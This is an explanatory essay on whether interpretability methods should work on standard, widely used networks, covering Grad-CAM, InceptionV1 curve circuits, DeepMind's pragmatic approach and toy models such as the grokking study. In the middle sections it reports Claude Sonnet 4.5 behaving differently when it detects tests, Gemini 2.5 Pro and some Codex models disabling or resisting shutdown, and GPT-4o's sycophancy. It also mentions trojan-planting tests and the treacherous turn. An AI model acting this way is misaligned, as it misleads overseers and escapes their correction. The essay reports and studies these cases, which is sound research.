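# The requirement that interpretability methods work on standard, widely used neural networks

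## What the requirement says and the terms it uses

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose how a network learns, but an automatic training process sets the numbers, which can be in the billions, that determine what it does. Even the network's developers usually can't explain in any detail how it arrives at an answer.

Chris Olah stated the requirement in *Interpretability*, a 2021 document for grant applicants: "Methods should be possible to apply to standard, widely used neural networks." He was taking one side in a disagreement among researchers about which networks to start on. The document set out one of the four research directions in *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The organisation was offering up to a million dollars over two years for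 work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems more capable than their designers to do what the designers intend.

The sentence stood fourth in a list of six. Olah called them "desiderata", and wrote that projects should meet them:

1. The research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
2. A rigorous account of one narrow aspect of a model is preferable to a less rigorous account of the whole.
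3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms that nobody anticipated, so they should not start from assumptions about what the network computes.
4. Methods should be possible to apply to standard, widely used networks.
5. Methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of networks.
6. Given enough human effort, methods should plausibly scale to complete understanding. The effort must not grow exponentially with the size of the model or the complexity of the computation.

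The purpose was to audit networks. Olah compared a network's parameters to the assembly instructions of a computer program. Someone who could translate the parameters back into readable algorithms could look for dangers no one had thought to test for, much as programmers do when they review code.

The preference for narrow work is compatible with the demand for a path to full understanding if narrow results add up. The condition on effort matters here because it concerns how fast the work grows with the size of the model. If each extra neuron adds a day of work, a model ten times the size needs ten times the staff. But if each extra neuron doubles the work, thirty more neurons multiply it by about a billion, which no funder can pay for.

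### Two standard networks and their parts

The document gives "an ImageNet classifier or modern language model" as examples, but Olah did not define "standard". Judging by these examples, a standard network is a widely used type of network that its developers trained in the ordinary way for performance and did not alter to make it easier to explain.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The most widely used version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. An ImageNet classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each category. The classic ImageNet classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form a feature map, a grid with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters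 to the feature maps of earlier ones, so the network can use edges to detect wheels and wheels to detect cars.

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for every token and adds to it layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

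$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$. The attention module, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron, $\mathrm{MLP}$, then processes each token separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the state after the attention update.

In both kinds of network, the parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets, such as the entries of a filter. They stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, such as the values in a feature map.

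A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. Olah's example comes from InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One of its neurons responds to wheels, and a neuron in a later layer responds to cars. Someone who knows this can explain the weights between them, which should be positive at the bottom and nowhere else because cars have their wheels at the bottom.

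Many neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Olah imagined an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, which looks like bias. It is less clear what the auditor should conclude if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. One proposed cause of such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of these directions. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons with several meanings can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for all its features.

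A post-hoc method explains a network after training and requires no change to the training itself. A network is interpretable by design if its developers changed its architecture or training to make its workings easier to explain. Olah allowed for such networks, provided they perform as well and train as easily as ordinary ones.

### A small piece of a large network

Researchers can meet the requirement without explaining a whole language model. According to Olah, the largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered by 2021 was a group of curve detectors in InceptionV1 with about 50,000 parameters. Olah proposed several tests for full understanding, including having a theory of what every neuron does, checked layer by layer, and being able to explain every parameter. The most demanding test was to rebuild the network by hand without consulting the original. Researchers' understanding of the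 curve circuits roughly met all of these tests. In InceptionV1 as a whole, the work had covered about 30 per cent of the neurons.

A toy network is a very small network, usually trained on an artificial task, that researchers build in order to study it. It might also have 50,000 parameters, but the curve detectors formed in a network trained to classify photographs, so any method that worked on them has already worked on part of a standard network. A method developed on a toy network has yet to be shown to work on a standard one. Strictly read, Olah's sentence restricts methods and not which networks researchers study, so it doesn't rule out work on toy networks. Researchers who do that work still need to give a reason to think that the method will carry over.

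### What "apply to" can mean

The words "apply to" cover several demands. At the least, the network must have the parts that the method works on. A stricter reader would add that the researcher must not add layers to the network or retrain it, because an explanation of the altered network may not hold for the one people use. The method must also be feasible to run, since one that needs more computing power than any laboratory can buy applies to a large model only in theory.

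A method can run on an unaltered network with little compute and still produce a false explanation of it. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes, not just something plausible. Checking faithfulness requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the network works, which is scarce for standard networks.

"Possible to apply" most naturally means that the method runs on the network as it is. In Olah's list, the condition on scaling covers the resources a method needs, and the preference for rigour covers faithfulness, though more loosely.

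### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Heatmaps for image classifiers show how these demands come apart. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wanted to show which regions of a photograph led a classifier to its answer. Their technique, class activation mapping (CAM), depends on a particular ending to the network. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ in the last convolutional layer, at row $i$ and column $j$. A global average pooling layer reduces each map to its average over all $Z$ positions, and the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of those averages:

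$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The weight $w^c_k$ links map $k$ to class $c$. Since this is all multiplication and addition, the order of the sums doesn't matter. Summing over the maps first leaves one number for each position, and those numbers are the class activation map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The class score equals the average of the map's values, so each value shows how much its position contributes to that score. Researchers enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and lay it on top.

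AlexNet and VGG, two of the best-known classifiers of the time, instead pass their feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, so no single weight links a map to a class. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced the final layers with a new convolutional layer, a pooling layer and a new output layer, and trained the result further on the 1.3 million ImageNet images. They put the usual loss of accuracy at 1 to 2 per cent. The share of images for which the top-scoring category was wrong rose by somewhat more, from 31.2 to 33.4 per cent for VGG and from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent for AlexNet, though two extra convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's figure to 44.9 per cent.

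GoogLeNet already ended in the layers CAM needs, so CAM ran on it without changes to the network. Zhou and colleagues still modified it to get a finer map, with 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7, and its error rate rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for any of this. In place of the weight $w^c_k$, which exists only in networks with the right ending, they used gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly, and standard software computes it for any ordinary network. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get an importance for that map, and then combines the maps as before:

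$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap shows only evidence for the class. On a network that ends the way CAM requires, every gradient in map $k$ equals $w^c_k / Z$, and so does their average. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as CAM, scaled by a constant and with negative values set to zero.

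With Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues could use a standard VGG-16 network without altering it. Its error rate stayed at 30.4 per cent, against 33.4 per cent for the version altered for CAM, and the two methods were about equally good at locating objects. Grad-CAM also worked on networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures, as long as they had convolutional layers. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) credit Grad-CAM with turning CAM from "a special architectural property" into a practical post-hoc tool.

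Grad-CAM also takes little compute: one forward pass and a partial backward pass per image. It can help find bias in training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78 per cent of the training images of doctors, and women in 93 per cent of those of nurses. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

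Still, Grad-CAM would not have met Olah's first condition, because its heatmap shows where the evidence is in the image but not how the network used it.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can make its heatmap unfaithful. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with activation 1, and the later layers use the left one (gradient 1) but ignore the right one (gradient 0). The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both positions 0.5 and highlights a place that had no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient and so gives 1 and 0. They proved that HiResCAM is faithful for convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer. For networks with CAM's ending, which include ResNets,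 DenseNets and GoogLeNet, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all agree when applied at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM therefore has a guarantee of faithfulness on the networks that CAM could already handle, but not on the additional networks that Grad-CAM can be applied to.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether heatmaps highlight parts of an image that a network cannot use. They had to build in the ground truth, so they trained a VGG-style network on ImageNet with some of its weights fixed at zero, which prevented the bottom 24 per cent of an image from affecting the output. The right category was still among the network's top five answers 87 per cent of the time. They then made 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the bottom strip, where a faithful heatmap would be blank. On a scale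 from 0 (no heatmap activity in the strip) to 1 (all of it in the strip), Grad-CAM averaged about 0.22. Of the eight methods they tried, only HiResCAM scored zero, but its maps were blank over 61 per cent of the image, including regions that could affect the output.

Even the weakest demand, that a method should run, becomes unclear when the standard network changes. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and treat the patches as tokens. They lack the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM was designed for. A programmer can still produce a heatmap by taking a table of activations from one of at least six places in each layer, arranging the tokens back into a grid and applying Grad-CAM's formula. But attention mixes information from the whole picture into every token, so a bright square may not show where the evidence was, and the heatmap's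 meaning depends on which table the programmer chose. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a close relative on such models, most of which did not fully explain how they had adapted it.

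## The case for working on the networks people use

Adapting a method to each new kind of standard network takes effort, but people who use an audit to decide whether to release a model need to know about that particular model. Similarly, programmers reviewing code before a release read the code that is going to run.

Findings about one network may not hold for another, even if the two behave alike. Suppose researchers can't interpret a large model, so they study a small one that gives the same answers to ten thousand test questions, and they find nothing dangerous in it. The large model may still contain a dangerous rule that takes effect only on inputs unlike any of the test questions, and the matching answers are hardly evidence against this. To rule it out, the researchers would have to show that the two models work the same way inside, which requires looking inside the large one. A small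 network can still be a good place to practise a method, and it can replace the large one if a developer is willing to deploy it.

Some of the behaviour that worries auditors also doesn't occur in small networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, makes this point. Researchers had theorised for years that a model might act differently when it detects a test, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it often enough to make its safety scores misleading, and researchers partly corrected for this by subtracting a direction, called a steering vector, from its activations. Olah had argued in 2021 that a large model could have a safety problem that a smaller version lacked, because abilities such as arithmetic sometimes appear abruptly as models grow.

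Researchers can partly get round this by deliberately training a behaviour into a model, called a model organism, so that they know what they put in. Google DeepMind supports the practice for specific behaviours, but warns that open-ended exploration of such a model may only turn up quirks of its construction. One commenter on the statement argued that future models will be harder to evaluate, more aware of their situation and possibly deceptive, so an artificial model with those properties may be a better stand-in for them than an ordinary current one. The argument has some merit, because the networks people use today are also substitutes for the future systems that some researchers worry about.

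Research on a shared network also builds on itself. Olah pointed out that a neuron is easier to understand once the neurons it connects to are understood, so each result on InceptionV1 makes the next one easier. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 conference talk, Olah called InceptionV1 "the obvious target given our investment". This is a reason for researchers to agree on a network, but they could agree on a small one. Networks also go out of use. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and auditing it today would protect few people.

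### Unknown safety problems and the neurons of CLIP

Olah's version of the argument is based on the difference between known and unknown safety problems. Developers can anticipate or easily observe a known problem, so testing catches it and human feedback can probably correct it. An unknown problem is one that nobody thinks to test for and that people giving feedback wouldn't notice. Developers may also foresee a problem but be unable to tell whether training has removed it. Olah's extreme case is the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other goals afterwards. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model passes them. This is why Olah wanted auditors to be able to read a network the way programmers read code.

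Studying the networks people use can turn up surprises, as it did with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. In its highest layers, OpenAI researchers found neurons for geographical regions, facial expressions, religious imagery and famous people. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of the character and the written word "spider".

Olah drew attention to neurons related to age, religion, mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status. Research on bias mostly dealt with a few categories such as race and gender, so an auditor following it would not have tested for pregnancy. The researchers could also trace the effects of some of these neurons, including one that responded to Asian culture and raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured".

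An auditor who finds a neuron related to pregnancy knows where to look, but the neuron is not yet a safety failure. CLIP can also often recognize San Francisco in a photograph, yet the researchers found no neuron for the city, nor a combination such as "California" plus "city" that would explain the ability. An auditor who goes through a model neuron by neuron could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

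### How researchers read the curve circuits

Reverse engineering a neural network requires finding out what its neurons respond to and explaining how its weights produce those responses. The best early example of the second step is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how ten neurons each come to respond to curves in a different orientation.

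The researchers first had to learn what the neurons in earlier layers respond to, because a weight between two neurons is hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons detect. They collected the photographs that activated a neuron most and used feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. For the curve neurons, they also drew artificial curves and rotated them step by step to see when the response faded.

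The algorithm read off the weights builds curves out of simpler shapes. Neurons near the input detect edges. Later neurons combine edges into lines, lines into rough curves, and rough curves into clean ones. A curve neuron has positive weights to line neurons wherever a line would run along its curve. For an arch, that means a rising line on the left, a level one at the top and a falling one on the right.

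Many of the circuits' 50,000 parameters are near copies of one another, so they don't all need separate explanations. The ten curve neurons do the same job at ten orientations, and many of the neurons that feed them also come in rotated sets. Someone who has explained the weights for one orientation can rotate that explanation to get the others. Researchers call this symmetry equivariance. According to Olah, it can simplify circuits in the early layers by as much as a factor of 50, which would leave about 1,000 parameters to explain.

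Cammarata and colleagues then tested their theory by writing a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of replacement neurons over five layers, using the theory and not the trained values. These hand-written neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained ones did. The hand-written neurons were less robust to colours and textures, so the theory had captured the central idea but not everything training had added.

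A wrong theory would be very unlikely to produce working curve detectors, so their success is strong evidence that researchers can understand part of a standard classifier. But curves are a favourable case, because they are easy to draw and therefore easy to test, and they have a symmetry that simplifies much of the analysis. Olah left open whether language models have anything comparable. A language model with 100 billion parameters is also two million times as large as the curve circuits.

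### What 30 per cent of InceptionV1 meant

In slides from 2020, Olah estimated that researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", or 30 per cent. They understood about 80 per cent of the neurons in early vision, the layers nearest the input, so they must have understood less than 30 per cent of the rest. These figures cover only what the neurons respond to. The curve circuits, where researchers had also explained the weights, make up roughly 1 per cent of the network's several million parameters.

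The 2021 document repeated the estimate, and there appears to be no later count for the whole network. Researchers have returned to InceptionV1 since then, but the work on curves has improved the map of early vision, which was already the best-understood part. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) addressed a major limitation of the original project: neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Gorton used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. This split some of the mixed neurons into simpler features. Gorton also found additional curve detectors for orientations that fell between those of the original ones.

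*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes a method that learns features in blocks instead of one at a time. A single block covered curves of every orientation, whereas the original neurons and the sparse autoencoder both needed a separate unit for each narrow range of orientations. The block also helped with the old puzzle of why some families of curve neurons respond the same way to a curve and to that curve turned upside down. One component of the block has this same property.

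Curve detectors also appear in other networks. *Curve Detectors*, the companion article to *Curve Circuits*, reports them in every vision model its researchers had explored in detail. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a vision transformer also builds them out of line detectors, despite its very different architecture. This gives some support to the idea that work on a shared network accumulates. Gorton could look for missing curve detectors because earlier researchers had catalogued the others in the same network.

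### Casper's engineering argument

Google DeepMind credits several people with making its case earlier, among them the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper. In 2023, Casper pointed out that although a database held more than 5,000 interpretability papers, the research had produced few tools that could compete with other methods in practice, and engineers seldom used them in real applications.

Casper blamed the way researchers judge their own work. Suppose someone uses feature visualisation on a neuron and sees a dog in the resulting image. The idea that the neuron detects dogs is still only a hypothesis. Checking that photographs of dogs activate the neuron helps, but the neuron could be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. Casper wanted researchers to do something useful with the interpretation, such as removing the neuron to see whether the network changes as they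 predicted. Researchers who rely on intuition will also tend to favour methods that explain simple mechanisms, because those explanations are easier to understand.

Casper had a similar worry about methods that researchers had demonstrated only on very small networks and toy problems. Casper accepted that small-scale work usually has to come first, but thought it had little direct value without a realistic path to larger systems. Engineers seldom need tiny networks, because for such simple tasks they can often use another kind of model that people can read without special tools.

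Casper and several coauthors also built the kind of test they wanted to see. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes the network give a wrong answer when a certain trigger appears in the picture. People then tried to identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test, using images that nine methods had generated from the network. Even the better methods led to the right answer less than half the time on average, and people did best with all nine together. Three of the four feature visualisation methods did poorly. This is a concern for the work on InceptionV1, which relied on feature visualisation to name neurons, although the researchers there checked the names against other evidence. One limitation of the test is that Casper's team knew the right answers only because it had tampered with the network.

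Two years later, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford professor Potts (2025) judged that interpretability had still not proved itself in safety work. Potts listed several cases in which it had helped to improve models, but reported no comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem through further training and a new system prompt, without needing circuit analysis as far as the public knows.

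Potts also asked what to do if one's livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model in a particular deployment. Potts's answer was to rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose the model's weaknesses, and to invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. So Potts accepted that the deployed model is the one to examine, but would not yet rely mainly on interpretability to examine it. Potts's advice to the field included analysing problems that matter, not only toy problems.

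### Google DeepMind's pragmatic version

Nanda's team reached a similar view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which then did worse than simpler methods on several practical tests. The team had been measuring how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, but in hindsight it did not know how much a better score mattered.

The team now starts from a goal for future systems, such as detecting deception, which it calls a North Star. Since nobody can study future systems yet, the researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. For example, they might try to detect when a model lies about having faked test results. If they succeed, they have probably learned something true, and the task's link to the goal makes that knowledge more likely to be useful. The team warns that a proxy can mislead.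 A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but fail to detect real deception.

Researchers should try the simplest methods first. They can change the prompt, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), use steering vectors, or use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. They should develop something more elaborate only after these have failed.

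Its investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro is an example of this approach. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it received a warning that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

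The researchers did not need to look at Gemini's activations or parameters, and their work would not have met Olah's first condition, which requires a map from parameters to algorithms. Work that produces such maps is usually called mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind agrees that much of what it now recommends falls outside that category, and considers the label unimportant.

Nanda's team is stricter than Olah in one respect, though. His condition restricts only methods, while the team wants most of the research itself to take place on modern models. It leaves toy networks and small language models such as GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to explore, because they are so artificial and so far from current systems that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It makes exceptions for projects with a convincing goal and proxy task. Work on InceptionV1,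 the network Olah thought closest to being fully understood, would presumably need such an exception too.

### The objection from basic science

The first commenter on the team's statement objected to planning research around its expected impact. The commenter argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he worked it out, and he might never have started if he had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years.

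Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, defended curiosity with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, a plainly useful product. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still hours from port. The senators saw the military use and doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long been working on the major scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised example conflicts less with the view of Nanda's team, which does not object to curiosity as long as researchers test what they find.

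The team expected this objection and conceded much of it. They wrote that undirected research may well produce the most important insights, and that reviewing every exploration after about two weeks may sacrifice some of them. Team members disagree about how much weight this deserves. But the team argues that many researchers are drawn to curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so the field probably does more of it than its value justifies, and an additional researcher would do more good on pragmatic work. The two-week limit is meant to force a decision, and researchers who still have ideas can choose to continue. The strength of this argument depends on what the rest of the field is doing. The team thinks most researchers are not taking a pragmatic approach, but admits that it is hard to tell how many are attempting full reverse engineering.

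Some of the team's own examples support the critics. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. Researchers on another project Lindsey supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they arrived at something they could test. Nanda's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance, and that few other researchers have these advantages.

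One can accept the whole objection and still keep Olah's requirement. Neither the commenter nor Bau asked for smaller networks, and Bau's examples of basic science include research on where GPT models store facts, which is work on standard language models.

### Whether full understanding is the aim

Both Olah and Nanda's team want researchers to study the models people use, but they disagree about how much of a model researchers should try to understand. Olah aspired to reverse engineer one modern network completely, as a step towards a general method for networks of any size. Nanda's team has given up that goal, though it still wants some researchers to pursue it.

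The team has several reasons to doubt that near-complete understanding of a network is feasible. Superposition remains a serious obstacle, and sparse autoencoders still leave out part of the activations they are meant to reproduce. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Current models also write long chains of thought and use outside tools, which adds far more computation to explain than a single pass through the network. The team suspects that networks have some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules of thumb that may never be worth working out. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, added that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to the steering result on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which needed only the difference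 in activations between a pair of prompts.

Partial understanding is less useful for unknown safety problems, however, because it mostly helps answer questions that somebody has thought to ask. Sparse autoencoders can do a little more, since the team found them good at turning up things that nobody was looking for. But an auditor must cover the whole model to conclude that it contains no dangerous algorithm.

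*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the older aim a few days after the team's statement appeared. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, expects future AI systems to look very different from current ones. Developers who know only that a safety method works may find out too late that it has stopped working, and knowing why it works gives them a better chance of foreseeing this. One commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. An auditor can't avoid this problem by asking narrower questions, since even a narrow claim about a model is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. If the commenter is right, the review that Olah hoped for could make unknown problems less likely but never rule them out.

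The work Gao describes also doesn't start with the networks people use. Researchers instead train new models from scratch in a form that is easier to read. They hope to learn from a fully readable GPT-1, a small language model by current standards, how to make a readable GPT-2.

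## The case for starting with small networks

The hope of learning from a small model how to read a larger one is at least as old as Olah's requirement. When his call for proposals came out in 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made much of the case for starting small in a reply, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*. Christiano thought the field's problem was that researchers almost never had a good understanding of what was going on in a network, rather than that they had good methods that scaled badly. He therefore thought they should mostly ignore scale until they had become very good at explaining small pieces.

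Christiano gave several reasons not to worry about scaling. In the worst case, a machine could probably repeat the steps a person takes to understand a network, with little enough computation to be practical for even the largest models. Researchers should also learn something general about networks from each circuit they explain, and people who know how to do the job well can probably write an algorithm that does it at scale. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly suggests that patterns recurring across small models could make methods more efficient. Christiano also doubted that computing power would be the obstacle. If it were, interpretability would be one of the easier parts of machine learning, and progress would be very fast.

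The argument from automation works only if there is a procedure to automate. Olah's condition on effort also still applies, since even automated labour can't keep up if the effort required grows exponentially. Christiano said he would change his mind if many circuits had been explained without the work getting easier or anyone learning anything general. In 2021, very few circuits had been explained outside the early layers of vision models.

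Christiano's view was still close to Olah's. He wrote that he "basically totally" agreed with the call and would lean slightly further towards studying tiny parts of networks. Those parts can belong to large networks, and Christiano was "somewhat more excited" about analysing large transformers trained as language models, since they probably resemble the long-term problem more closely. He considered a piece understood if researchers could replace it with their own version without making the network worse. By that standard, even the work on curve circuits was unfinished, because in a preliminary test the hand-written version recovered only half of the accuracy that InceptionV1 lost without its curve neurons.

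Christiano still expected the work to be more tractable on smaller models. He suspected that as models grow, their most readable parts become easier to understand and their least readable parts harder, so a researcher who moves to large models too early may make progress only on the easy parts. Olah worried, by contrast, that a network of modest size may lack the capacity to form the clean concepts found in a larger one, a problem he called the "Valley of Confused Abstractions". Christiano was sceptical of this but deferred somewhat to Olah's experience. He conceded that a project on a handwritten-digit classifier might only clarify what it means to understand a linear regression.

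### A network that adds by turning round a circle

In a small enough network, a researcher can inspect every weight and try every possible input. Training takes little compute, so the researcher can easily retrain the network with different settings to see whether a finding was an accident. They can also choose a task with a known mathematical structure, or even decide in advance what the network should contain.

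Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind now steers people away from toy networks, led one of the best-known studies of this kind. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12, so 60 plus 70 is 17 (130 minus 113). There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on all the rest.

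The network first memorised its training examples and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

To see how the network does the sum, place the numbers from 0 to 112 evenly round a circle, about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 60 lies at 191.2 degrees and 70 at 223.0 degrees. Adding the angles gives 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles and combines them by a standard identity:

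$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs and $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. A matching identity gives the sine of the sum. The output weights then score every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. But with steps of 3.19 degrees, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The trained network mainly used five larger steps, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as big, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer, 17, gets a total of 5. The answer 18 gets 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, a total of about −2.

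People can find patterns in almost any large table of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways:

- They looked for the five frequencies (the five step sizes) in the weights. The matrix that turns the activations of the neurons into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent.
- They tried to predict individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a short formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. Putting the formulas in place of those neurons raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, by only 3 per cent and left its accuracy unchanged.
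- They deleted frequencies from the output. Deleting any one of the five made the network clearly worse, and deleting any other did no harm. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

The test with the formulas is close to what Christiano had asked for. Deleting everything except the five frequencies also improved performance, which is hard to explain unless those frequencies account for nearly all of the network's ability to do the task.

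Knowing the algorithm let the researchers watch it form. The circuit formed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. Measuring a partly formed circuit could therefore give some warning of abilities that appear abruptly, which Olah worries about. But the researchers found their measures only after they had explained the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. They also wrote that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods.

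Small networks are quick to train repeatedly, and later work shows why that is useful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers had used three to eight frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. Changing the training settings also led to different circuits. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers them all. Without such a common description, a careful explanation of one trained network is weak evidence about how another works, even on the same task.

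Multiplication modulo a prime seemed to be a harder case. Researchers had looked for a few strong frequencies and found that the networks used all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of mathematical tool. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, a few frequencies stand out again, and the network turns out to add the exponents on a circle. So an apparently unreadable network can have a simple algorithm. Mathematicians had long understood this task, which helped, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model does when it writes an essay.

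### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition is difficult to study in a language model because nobody has the true list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got round this by making up the features themselves. Their network receives a list of $n$ numbers, one for the strength of each feature, and has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions $m$ and then recover it:

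$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Here $x$ is the original list, $h$ is the compressed version and $x'$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W$ is the direction representing one feature, and $b$ is a set of adjustable offsets. Training penalises reconstruction errors, more heavily for features the researchers marked as important.

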